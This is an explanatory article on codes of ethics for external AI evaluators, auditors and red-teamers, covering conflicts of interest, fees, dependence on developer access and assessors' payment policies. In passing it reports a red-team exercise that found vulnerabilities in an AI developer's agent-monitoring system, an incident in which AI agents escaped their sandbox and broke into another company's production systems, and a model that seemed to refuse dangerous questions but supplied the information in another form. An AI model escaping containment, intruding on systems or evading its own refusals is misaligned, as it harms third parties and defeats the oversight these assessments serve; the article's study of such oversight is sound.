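# Codes of professional ethics for external AI evaluators, auditors and red-teamers

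## Who the external assessors are and what a code of ethics is

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), test their models before releasing them, and increasingly they invite outsiders to test them too. An external assessor is a person or organisation that examines a developer's AI systems or practices without working for that developer. Governments, business customers, insurers and investors use assessors' reports, and the public bears much of the risk if a report is wrong. Few of these people can check the assessors' work themselves. Many important details are confidential for good reasons and take an expert to interpret, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

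Accountants, doctors and engineers are in a similar position towards the people who depend on them, and their professions have adopted codes of ethics, which are written rules on how members must behave towards clients, the public and each other. External AI assessment is a much newer occupation. Assessors may need a code written for their work, or the codes of older professions may be enough.

### Evaluators, auditors and red-teamers

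An evaluator measures what a model can do or tends to do. Typically the evaluator gives the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyses the responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. The product is a measurement, such as a score or a success rate. In November 2026, for example, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported on how well publicly available models perform at the skills that could speed up AI research itself, and found those skills harder and harder to measure. They work at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Developers use such results when they decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Others read them for their own purposes: AI researchers and Wall Street investors study METR's chart of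 how long a task AI systems can complete, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*

An auditor judges whether a developer's systems or practices meet a particular claim or criterion. Brundage and colleagues define the auditing of "frontier" AI, meaning models no more than a year behind the most capable, as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with evaluation against relevant standards. Both require deep access to non-public information. METR did work of this kind at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic had set itself a threshold, the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one, and said in its August risk report that it did not believe its models had reached it. METR spent 11 weeks examining that claim. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast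 as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure. An auditor's conduct therefore matters even to people who never meet the auditor, because outside readers have to trust its judgement, as they do METR's here.

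A red-teamer attacks a system, with permission, to find its failures. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, calls this adversarial testing and describes it as structured attempts to get round a model's safeguards with techniques a malicious person might use. The successful attacks go first to the developer's engineers, who have to fix the vulnerabilities before anyone else finds them. In March 2026 METR published an account of one such exercise. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) inside the company, and found several new vulnerabilities.

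All three examples come from METR, and this is representative of the field, where the same small organisation may measure a model and a few months later check a company's claims. A code that addressed only auditors would cover only part of that organisation's work.

The purpose of an engagement matters as well as the method. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes assessments that confirm a developer's own tests, assessments that test a safety claim with different methods, and assessments that supplement the developer's staff with expertise or capacity. Someone who designs a biology test because the developer has no biologist available is closer to a contractor than to a check on the company. An outsider who reads "third-party tested" in a product announcement may not be able to tell which service the developer bought.

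Internal testers fall outside the term. They are the developer's employees, they usually know its systems better than any visitor, and their employer decides what they test and what they may publish. Their number is uncertain. The business-intelligence firm Glass.ai searched public profiles and company websites and counted 373 people in full-time safety work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Three of the four companies told the columnist who commissioned the estimate that it was too low, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*

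Government institutes, such as the AI Security Institute in Britain, also test models from outside, but they answer to a government and can draw on its authority. They are not fully separate from private assessors. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reported that in early 2025 the American institute, then called the US AI Safety Institute, chose Scale AI, whose main business is supplying training data for AI, as the first private evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf. METR lists the British institute among its funders.

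### Embedded assessment

Until recently, most outside assessors of frontier models ran their tests through an API provided by the developer, often shortly before release. An API is a software connection that carries requests to the model and returns its answers. This arrangement suits questions about the model but is of little use for questions about the company, such as whether its staff notice when an AI agent misbehaves or whether an agent can get around the restrictions on its access.

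*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes embedded assessment, in which the assessor gets access to internal systems, staff and documents comparable to that of an employee who does similar work, usually on the developer's premises. The assessor can try out the monitoring tools, interview the engineers who built them, read the incident reports and follow up surprises on the spot. Sensitive material also stays in the building, which makes it easier for a developer to show it. Inspectors in nuclear power, banking and meat production already work on site.

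Charnock and colleagues count METR's three-week exercise at Anthropic as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The second followed an accident in July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI escaped their sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, investigated the agents' behaviour and spent six days on site at OpenAI. They could not question the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly, and there was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Both engagements were short and narrow. Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessment to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter.

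In October 2026, a METR team began receiving employee-like access at Anthropic under a standing arrangement, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The aim is to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of Anthropic's systems and the company's own. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic is also developing two lower tiers of access, and assessors on the lowest need the company's approval to publish.

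An assessor who works inside the developer's office, alongside the people whose work they judge, will come across secrets unrelated to the assignment. They face daily questions about loyalty and discretion that hardly arise for an assessor who tests the model through an API.

### What a code of ethics is

A code of ethics sets out how the members of an occupation must behave, whoever hires them. A professional body usually writes it, and people accept it when they join the body or get a licence.

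Most codes have similar rules. Rules on competence require members to turn down work they lack the skill for. For example, a good programmer who knows no virology should not sign off a test of biological-weapons risk. Rules on integrity require honesty, both in what members report and in what they leave out. Rules on independence deal with conflicts of interest, where an assessor's other interests or loyalties tend to distort the judgement that others rely on. Rules on confidentiality protect what the client reveals, normally with exceptions, which cause most of the disagreement. Codes often add duties to the public, which tell members what to do when the client's wishes conflict with other people's safety. Finally, disciplinary rules set out who hears complaints and whether a member can be expelled.

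Several other kinds of rule also govern these people, and they are easy to confuse. A case NPR reported in the autumn of 2026 helps to distinguish them. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before its release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit that schedule, but ended up with four business days.

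A technical standard specifies how to test, including which tasks to set, how to score them and how much time to allow. Several evaluators have voluntarily adopted a standard called AEF-1, which lists minimum operating conditions for an evaluation. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. There is less guidance on the tests themselves. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that evaluations of frontier capabilities lack technical standards and that different assessors' results are therefore hard to compare.

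The five days came from a contract between two parties. A contract binds only its parties, and either can sue the other for breaking it. It can also settle matters the public would like to know about, such as who decides what the final report contains. Brundage and colleagues found that developers who give assessors non-public information typically do so under custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

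SecureBio could also resolve never to accept less than ten days. That would be a house policy, a rule an organisation sets for itself. METR has several, including a published approach to protecting confidential information and notes on how to communicate surprising or nuanced findings. A house policy can be stricter than any code, but the organisation that wrote it can drop it, and a competitor can take the job on the terms SecureBio refused.

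Law binds people whether or not they have agreed to it. Charnock and colleagues cite an Illinois statute, SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with it. They also cite the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models. Those signatories are developers, so the Code is not a code of ethics for assessors. In both texts the developer has the duty to bring in an assessor, and how the assessor should behave is a separate matter.

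A code of ethics would address whether SecureBio may accept the work when it has only four days, whether it must tell readers how little time it had, and how far it should soften its conclusions. SecureBio disclosed the shortfall in a statement it made under AEF-1. The categories overlap because AEF-1 covers testing conditions but also includes questions about conflicts of interest, which would fit in a code of ethics.

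### The field at the end of 2026

The occupation is small. Most of the specialists are non-profits, and the better known include METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Redwood Research and SecureBio. There are also commercial firms such as Vals AI, which builds tests of how models perform in particular industries. It grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, CNBC (2026) reported. Large consultancies have entered the field too, and the most prominent is Accenture, through its AI business Faculty.

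Money has arrived quickly. METR announced on 14 August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Its total contributions for the whole of 2024 came to $13.6 million, according to CNBC, which took the figure from METR's most recent tax filing. The two numbers are not like for like, since a commitment is a promise that may pay out over several years. In October 2024, for example, the Audacious Project, a philanthropic funding initiative, committed about $38 million to METR and the research institute RAND for joint work on evaluations, as RAND (2024) announced. Growth on any reading has been steep, but people are harder to find than donors. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has described a struggle to hire enough researchers in spite of the money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit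 evaluating frontier AI systems?*

Demand for external assessors rose abruptly in September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman of OpenAI then also promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic announced an embedded partnership with Accenture in the middle of the month, while OpenAI was still finalising contracts with its assessors in October. On 29 September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

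These promises leave the developers with a large say in how outsiders examine them. Former government evaluators and others told the Associated Press, for *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), that the companies appeared to be trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols. When Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership, it conceded that there were as yet no standards for what embedded evaluators should have access to or how they should report their findings. California enacted two laws in September, one of which creates a state registry of AI auditors. As recently as January, though, Brundage and colleagues were still proposing an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors and a body to oversee them.

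An accountant who signs off false accounts can lose the right to practise. The METR employees with desks at Anthropic work under the general law, METR's policies and an agreement with Anthropic, the company they assess. An Accenture consultant doing similar work follows Accenture's policies instead of METR's. Whose rules bind these assessors when the developer's wishes conflict with the public's needs?

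## Whom the assessor serves, and how conflicts of interest arise

### Client and beneficiary

The client is the party that engages the assessor and agrees the terms, whether or not it pays. The beneficiaries are the people who rely on the assessment or bear the risk it concerns. A patient who consults a doctor is usually both, so a doctor who does right by the client fulfils most of the duties of the profession. In external AI assessment, by contrast, the client is the developer, while the beneficiaries include the hospital that buys the model, the official who permits its use and the people it might harm.

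The client also has most of the power. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that frontier developers largely decide what outsiders assess, who runs the tests, who pays, what becomes public and how to interpret the results. The developer controls the terms whether it commissions and pays for an assessment or only agrees to one.

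An assessor hired only to supplement the developer's staff serves only the developer. But if the developer publicly cites the work as an independent check, outsiders then rely on a judgement that the assessor never agreed to make for them. It is therefore worth agreeing on who the conclusion is for before the work starts.

### What a conflict of interest is

The usual definition comes from the philosopher Michael Davis. A person has a conflict of interest if and only if they are in a relationship that requires them to exercise judgement on someone else's behalf, and they have a special interest that tends to interfere with the proper exercise of that judgement. Judgement here means the part of the work that can't be done by formula. Deciding whether a score means that a model is safe to release takes much more of it than counting how many questions the model answered correctly.

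What counts as a conflict of interest depends on whom the assessor serves. If assessors owed their judgement only to the developer, wanting to please the developer would not be a conflict. It is one because the public also relies on that judgement. A code of ethics for assessors would therefore need to specify whom they serve for its rules on conflicts to be meaningful.

*Michael Davis' Commentary on "Taking a Position of Influence"* extends "interest" beyond money to pressures, loyalties and commitments that make a competent person less likely to do the job as a competent member of the profession would. Its example is an engineering professor whose university wants him on a committee that awards research grants, although he is applying for one himself. He may judge rival proposals too harshly, or try so hard to be fair that he judges them too kindly, and even he cannot know which he is doing.

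A conflict of interest is a situation that makes an assessor's judgement less reliable, by an amount and sometimes in a direction that nobody can measure. The US National Academies likewise define it as a set of circumstances that creates a risk to professional judgement. The risk exists even if the judgement turns out to be sound. A bias differs in that it leans in one direction, and readers could correct for it if they knew its size, as they would for a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy.

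Being honest does not protect an assessor from a conflict of interest. Valsan (2016), in *Fiduciary duties, conflict of interest and proper exercise of judgment*, traces this idea through the law on trustees and others who manage someone else's affairs. In an English case of 1889, people with the power to appoint "any other person" as trustee appointed themselves. The judge held the appointment invalid because no human being could be free of bias about their own fitness. Valsan argues that an older ethical view, which required people only to resist temptation, overestimates how well they can tell whether an interest has affected them. Self-interest works quickly and largely outside awareness, while following professional duty takes deliberate effort.

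Corruption is different from a conflict of interest, and more serious. An assessor who takes a bribe to change a finding has already betrayed the people who rely on it. According to the notes to a review essay, *Conflicts of Interest and Self-Dealing in the Professions* (2004), Davis holds that a bribe as such creates disloyalty or a crime, although the offer of one can create a conflict of interest.

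A conflict between two duties differs from a conflict of interest. The encyclopedia entry *Conflict of Interest* contrasts a doctor who could earn more from unnecessary treatment with a doctor whose obligations to two people conflict, which can happen without any gain to the doctor. An assessor who has promised confidentiality and then discovers a danger to the public faces the second kind of conflict. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine replacing the assessor with an equally skilled stranger. This would remove a conflict of interest, because the stranger has no stake in the outcome, but the stranger would still face a conflict of duties.

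Philosophers disagree about how broadly to define a conflict of interest. The 2004 review essay proposes that a conflict exists only where someone has difficulty doing their official duty because of competing interests. On that view, a man who cares nothing for his cousin has only an apparent conflict when he judges the cousin's work. Schwab (2019), in *Defining Conflicts of Interest in Terms of Judgment*, builds on Davis but defines the threat to good judgement as broadly as possible. The broader approach is more practical for rules about assessors, because outsiders can check whether an assessor has a relative at the company but not how the assessor feels about that relative.

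CEBE's encyclopedia entry *Conflict of interest* notes that having a conflict of interest is not in itself unethical. Its standard advice is to avoid conflicts where possible, disclose the rest and step back from the decision. Davis allows a professional to go ahead despite a conflict if the employer or client gives informed consent and the work will not bring the profession into disrepute. The consent requirement fits AI assessment badly. If an assessor hopes for a job at the developer, the developer has good reason to consent, because the conflict favours it. The conflict may hurt the beneficiaries, but nobody asks for their consent. The assessor therefore has to disclose the conflict to the report's readers as well as to the client.

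### Independence in fact and in appearance

An assessor is independent in fact if their judgement is free of distortion, and independent in appearance if an informed outsider would believe it is. Either can exist without the other. An assessor whose sister works for the developer may judge its models impartially and still look compromised. An assessor who secretly plans to apply for a job there will look independent even if the plan distorts their judgement.

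Appearances matter because readers have nothing else to go on. Davis points out that people who do not know the truth cannot tell the appearance of wrongdoing from actual wrongdoing, and that the appearance can do as much damage. He also says that more information would dispel a mere appearance. A professional who cannot supply that information before the harm is done has to count the harm as a reason against taking the job.

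Assessors of frontier AI often cannot show outsiders that they are independent. The contract may be confidential, and the developer may redact the reasoning behind the assessor's conclusions, as Anthropic did with most of METR's reasoning about AI's contribution to Anthropic's research. METR may have been entirely independent, but readers outside the company cannot confirm this from the redacted argument, so they rely on what they know about METR's ties to Anthropic.

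### Fees and repeat business

Fees are the most familiar source of conflict. Even when payment does not depend on the findings, the developer decides who gets the next job. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they examine may end up "rubber stamping", as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Changing the method of payment may only replace one conflict with another. The philosopher Michael Bayles, quoted in the 2004 review essay, argued that professionals who charge for each service have an interest in doing too much, and those on a flat fee in doing too little. An assessor on a flat fee would gain by running fewer tests.

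In 1981, the accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo gave the classic account of repeat business in auditing. She defined audit quality as the probability that the auditor both discovers a problem and reports it. Independence concerns how likely an auditor who has found a problem is to report it. The first audit of a new client is expensive because the auditor has to learn how the company works, and changing auditors costs the client money too. In later years the existing auditor can therefore charge somewhat more than the work costs, earning an extra profit that economists call a quasi-rent. Firms compete for this profit by offering the first audit cheaply, sometimes below cost. The client can end it at any time by dismissing the auditor, so an auditor has something to lose by reporting a problem unless it expects no further profit from that client.

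DeAngelo argues that having many clients discourages an auditor from hiding a problem for any one of them. If the concealment is discovered, other clients leave because their own audits are now worth less, so larger firms have more profit to lose.

In a simplified version of the comparison, an auditor has *n* clients, each worth the same future profit *R*. An adverse report drives the client away with probability *p*, so honesty costs *pR* on average. Concealment is discovered with probability *q*, and a share *s* of the other clients then leave, so concealment costs *qs*(*n* − 1)*R* on average. Honesty is more profitable for the auditor when *qs*(*n* − 1) is greater than *p*.

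In this invented example, each client is worth $1 million in future profit to the assessor, and an adverse report has a 40% chance of losing the client. If the assessor hides adverse findings, there is a 5% chance that this is discovered, in which case half of the other clients leave.

| | Five clients | Two hundred clients |
|---|---|---|
| Future profit from all clients | $5 million | $200 million |
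| Expected loss from an adverse report | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| That loss as a share of future profit | 8% | 0.2% |
| Expected loss from concealment | $100,000 | about $5 million |

Staying quiet leaves the small assessor $300,000 better off but costs the large firm more than $4.5 million. The costs of staying quiet and speaking up are equal at 17 clients.

An assessor that works only with frontier developers will struggle to find 17 clients. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty when discussing limits on the share of revenue an auditor may take from one client, and note that working for other kinds of company would help. They also want a large and varied pool of auditors, which makes sense because it would bring in more expertise and avoid a single point of failure. But if more auditors share the same few developers, each auditor has fewer clients and depends more on each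 one. By DeAngelo's reasoning, a large consultancy such as Accenture is safer than a small specialist, though its other business creates conflicts of its own.

The protection also depends on how the other clients react. Companies leave a discredited accounting firm because investors stop trusting the accounts it signs. A developer might be content with a lenient assessor until regulators, insurers or customers stopped accepting its reports.

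### Experiments on unconscious bias

In DeAngelo's account, the auditor knows the truth and calculates whether to report it. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether a conflict of interest biases auditors earlier, while they are still forming an opinion.

One experiment involved 139 professional auditors, with five years' experience on average, from one of the four largest accounting firms in the United States. Each auditor read five invented cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer, such as whether a company could record revenue now or had to defer it. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor considering putting money into it. All then said whether the company's accounts complied with the rules and what the correct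 accounting would be.

People who imagined working for the company approved its accounts in 29% of cases (about 1.5 out of five), compared with 21% (about one out of five) for those who imagined working for the investor. This difference was statistically significant (p = .037). Their own valuations also leaned towards the company, but not significantly (p = .081).

The gap is modest, but the participants were under little pressure. Their jobs and income did not depend on their answers, and they did not have to justify them to anyone. They also had reason to be careful, because the consent form was entitled "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. However, the experiment had no neutral group, so some of the gap may come from auditors who became stricter on the investor's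 behalf. The result shows that the imagined employer affected the answers, but not which group was closer to the truth.

A second experiment tested whether people can set a bias aside when they are paid to. Moore and colleagues put 112 members of the public into groups of four, made up of a company's buyer, its seller and an agent for each. The agents first gave a public opinion of the company's value, which they had a reason to slant. They then gave a private estimate that only the experimenters would see, and earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of a panel of professors' valuation of $14 million. A third experiment varied how close the agent was to the client. In both experiments, the agents' private estimates were still biased toward their clients. Moore and colleagues conclude that the agents believed their own slanted assessments.

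These were amateurs with a few dollars at stake, so the finding may not apply to an evaluator who has spent years studying AI risk. If it does, it weakens the protection that DeAngelo described, because the fear of exposure deters an assessor who knows they are hiding something but has little effect on one who sincerely thinks an ambiguous result is reassuring.

### Dependence on access

An assessor who refuses every payment can still lose a lot if a developer withdraws access. Only the developer can let the assessor test a model before release or see how the company monitors its AI agents. An assessor can replace money from one source with money from another, but only Anthropic can show METR Anthropic's incident reports. An assessor who loses access may also lose the findings that attract donors and the staff who joined to study the most capable models. In the formula above, refusing fees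 reduces *R*, but not to zero, because continued access also has value.

A developer can put pressure on an assessor without making a threat. It could offer the next model a week later, to a smaller team or to a different organisation, and cite security or a tight schedule. The assessor might never learn the reason, and could become more cautious anyway. Brundage and colleagues say that assessors "may face implicit pressure" to avoid findings or disclosures that could jeopardise future access. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* is an essay by an adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risks from AI. It says insiders told its author that they cannot say or do anything publicly against AI companies without losing access to the models.

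The insiders are anonymous, and Brundage and colleagues describe a risk rather than an incident. There is some evidence on the other side. SecureBio disclosed how little time OpenAI had given it, and METR reported the weaknesses it found in Anthropic's monitoring. Neither disclosure shows what an assessor would do with a finding that might stop a release.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) includes access in its definition of independence. Evaluators must be able to use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computing power, data and model access that the tests need. They must also be able to repeat the tests and continue the work over time. The paper counts a resource as the evaluator's own only if the provider cannot withdraw it at will. A philanthropic grant counts for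 the period it covers, and a company's free credits count only in part.

They applied this framework to twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI institutes. Evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the infrastructure had at most partial independence. The sample is small, and the result follows partly from the definition of independence, which already includes the ability to continue without the provider's approval. The framework is still useful for assessing unpaid evaluators, because someone who designs every test and writes the whole report can still depend on a company that could turn off the model.

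Law or contract can reduce this dependence. Brundage and colleagues want agreements to state in advance when a developer may restrict or revoke access, and to provide an independent mediator for disputes. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, they say, auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. Refusal would then count against the developer. Publicity has a similar effect, because outsiders would notice if METR's team at Anthropic suddenly left.

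### Shares, jobs, friends, funders and convictions

An assessor who owns shares in a developer gains when the shares rise and could lose money by writing a damaging report. A simple ban would exclude much of the available expertise, since many people who understand frontier AI got both their knowledge and their shares by working at these companies. Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they audit and disclose any indirect interests, and that others on the team disclose what they own. Such rules are awkward to apply to people with index funds, who may own a little of a listed developer without having chosen to, and to former employees of a private company, who may be unable to sell their shares quickly.

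Both past and prospective jobs with a developer create conflicts of interest. An assessor who used to work for the developer may feel loyal to it, or may have to judge systems they helped to build. One who hopes to work there has a reason to seem agreeable, whether or not the developer knows about that hope. Financial auditing uses cooling-off periods, during which a person may not move between the auditor and the audited company. Brundage and colleagues would apply them to AI audits, for moves in either direction. Where a long wait would rule out too many specialists, they would let a recent employee of the developer work on a narrow technical question as a subcontractor, but not lead the audit.

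A subcontractor might then do all the real work while the lead auditor is independent only on paper. This is one reason they suggest that lead auditors sign their findings. They cite evidence from financial auditing that requiring signatures improves results. A signature also gives readers a name to look up in the public register of affiliations and financial interests that Brundage and colleagues propose.

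Friendship is harder to regulate, because no register records it. Assessors and developers' safety staff attend the same conferences and sometimes share houses. Even an assessor with no financial stake and no plan to change jobs may have to defend a harsh finding to a friend over dinner. Recusal does not always help. In Davis's example, when the professor leaves the room, his departure reminds his colleagues whose proposal they are about to discuss.

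An assessor's closeness to the work can also improve the assessment. Kellogg Insight's *When the experts are biased* reports research on the committees that review grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health. A permanent reviewer who worked on related topics made a committee over 50% more sensitive to an application's quality. The gain from expertise outweighed the harm from bias, at least for funders seeking research that other scientists would cite. But those reviewers sat with colleagues who could disagree, and applicants did not control whether the reviewers could continue their careers. The result is a better argument for including insiders on a team of assessors than for letting one decide alone.

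A shared funder can link organisations indirectly. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* points out that the philanthropic foundation Open Philanthropy gave Apollo Research its initial funding and also funded OpenAI. A grantee may hesitate to publish something that makes its funder's other grants look unwise. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, describes evaluation organisations as caught in "an odd web of incentives and associations".

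Convictions can also distort judgement, often against the developer. Someone who has built a career on the belief that AI threatens humanity has a stake in finding danger. In *McTear v. Imperial Tobacco* (2005), a Scottish judge considered the tobacco company's well-paid experts less biased than unpaid ones who had devoted their careers to the research. An unpaid expert can clearly have something to protect, even if many people would disagree with the judge about tobacco. Kalkar and colleagues worry about both industry and ideological capture of AI assessment. They propose that assessors apply criteria lawmakers have set rather than decide for themselves which risks deserve regulation. Convictions shouldn't disqualify assessors, since that would exclude almost everyone who cares enough to do the work. Assessors can instead state their views, and a team can include people who disagree.

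### Are evaluators subordinate to developers?

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluation organisations are subordinate to developers, and that describing them as independent does harm. Developers decide whether and when evaluators get access, and they set the terms of the non-disclosure agreement. Evaluators then list the same companies as partners and treat the number of partnerships as a sign of success. The essay quotes an interview in which METR's chief executive said she would not describe its work so far as "actually providing meaningful oversight". METR had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, with no formal permission to alert anyone to a concern.

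One essay sets three conditions for independence. Evaluators should have a different culture from the developers', or they will test for the same things and miss the same failures. The two groups should not overlap too much socially, and they should not offer the same career prospects. The essay argues that METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute do not meet these conditions. For example, METR's chief executive worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and senior figures at the British institute came from the same two companies.

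Much of the response to the essay concerned its wider claim that evaluations are pointless without laws to act on them. One commenter said lawmakers find it easier to require evaluations when capable evaluators already exist. Another pointed out that regulation already exists, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. Illinois has since required audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Compulsory audits stop a developer from refusing every auditor, but a developer that can still choose its auditor keeps some of its power.

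A commenter argued that people move between regulators and industry in finance too, because expertise is rare, and that critics of an assessor's independence should point to particular bad decisions instead of personal connections. The author answered that connections are weaker evidence but still evidence, and are harder to hide than bad decisions. Both have a point, since a shared employer makes shared assumptions more likely but doesn't prove that a given report is wrong. The commenter called the fear of losing access a much better criticism.

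METR answered differently in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, saying it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. It described its priority as the science of evaluation and its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots. METR thus largely accepted the essay's description but rejected the accusation of pretence. An organisation developing methods can reasonably depend on a developer's cooperation, as long as nobody mistakes its results for a verdict on safety. METR's answer no longer covers all its work, because outsiders rely on its conclusion about Anthropic's risk report.

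"Subordinate" still seems too strong a word for an organisation that publishes findings a developer would rather not see, but "dependent" is fair. The social ties are a reason for disclosure and more varied teams, but the developer would still control access even if every evaluator came from outside the industry.

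## Who pays, and what other business is allowed

Assessors can do little about a developer's control over access, but they can decide whose money to take. Apollo Research, METR and SecureBio have each published rules on this, and they disagree on whether developers should pay for their own assessments.

### Three policies on payment

Apollo Research generally asks the organisation it works for to pay fair market value, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Apollo argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and that their field should model itself on larger, established industries, at least until better ways of paying exist.

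Requiring developers to pay a market price for assessments has other advantages. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford to have its product tested, and charitable money spent on that testing can't fund research that no company would buy. A market price also guards against abuse. A fee far above the going rate may be a disguised reward, while one far below it leaves the assessor hoping to recover the loss on later contracts, as DeAngelo described in accounting. But a market price is hard to establish at present, because only a handful of developers buy this work, from a handful of assessors.

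Apollo refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome or if the work would misrepresent its research. It accepts no miscellaneous grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in an organisation must stay out of its evaluation.

METR is funded mainly by donations and says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It took no payment for its report on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. It refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It names many of its donors, including foundations, pooled charitable funds and individuals. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office, the European Union body that oversees the most capable models.

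The best argument for METR's rule is that developers cannot cut METR's budget, because they do not provide it. METR can also choose questions that developers would never have paid it to ask, and it says that independent funding has been crucial to pursuing the most promising research. However, it receives free use of the companies' models, which it calls "significant free tokens". Adan and colleagues would count these only in part as METR's own, so its independence from developers' money is less complete than its accounts suggest. Few organisations could copy the policy, because a new assessor without METR's reputation would struggle to raise a fraction of what donors have promised METR.

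For some engagements with companies, SecureBio asks for enough to cover the cost of the assessment, and for others it accepts no payment. It discloses which in every public report, never lets funding depend on the results, and allows no AI developer organisational or financial control over its research. By DeAngelo's reasoning, a fee that only covers costs has an advantage, because an assessor that makes no profit on a client has no profit to lose by offending it. But those costs include salaries. If several staff depend on work from one developer, the organisation may have to dismiss them when the contract ends, which gives their manager a reason to avoid offending that developer.

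| | Apollo Research | METR | SecureBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee from the developer | Fair market value, as a general rule | None | Costs only, in some engagements |
| Pay that depends on the findings | Refuses | Does not arise, as it takes no fee | Refuses |
| Other money from developers | Refuses grants and investments from those it assesses | Refuses company money and donations from frontier companies' employees | Bars financial control and discloses funding |
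| Remaining conflicts | Recuses staff with a financial interest | Mitigates where possible and discloses the rest | Discloses |

All three policies prohibit pay that depends on the findings. Such pay is hard to justify because an evaluator who earns a bonus when a model passes has a financial stake in the result, in addition to the usual hope of being hired again.

The policies differ more on grants for work other than evaluation. In 2026 SecureBio announced a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI and has almost the same board. The money goes to the division that looks for signs of new outbreaks in wastewater and nasal swabs. A separate division, with its own leaders and budget, tests AI models, including OpenAI's. SecureBio says the grant gives neither the foundation nor the company any formal say over what SecureBio publishes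 about models.

The separation was tested while the grant was pending, when SecureBio's AI division assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The division reported that on several tests the model appeared to refuse a dangerous question but then gave the information in another form. This is good evidence that the prospect of $17.2 million did not silence the evaluators on that occasion. It doesn't rule out that they could gradually become more lenient, which would be hard to detect from any single report.

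Apollo's rule would forbid such a grant if the foundation and the company count as one organisation. They should count as one here, because a foundation whose wealth is largely a stake in the developer loses money when a report damages the developer. But a strict rule would have required SecureBio to give up money for detecting pandemics in order to protect the reputation of its AI tests.

### Accenture and Anthropic

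On 18 September 2026 Anthropic chose Accenture as its first partner for embedded evaluation. Accenture's Faculty business leads the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the work includes red-teaming models, testing their safeguards and assessing their alignment, or whether they behave as their developers intend. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluation.

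Anthropic pays Accenture directly. It cited the "importance and urgency of this work" as the reason, but said the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, noted how odd it was to announce an arrangement and a preference for a different one on the same day. Anthropic says no settled system for funding independent evaluation exists yet. In the meantime it plans to try different arrangements with different evaluators, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*, and it was already talking to METR about one in which METR would use its own funds.

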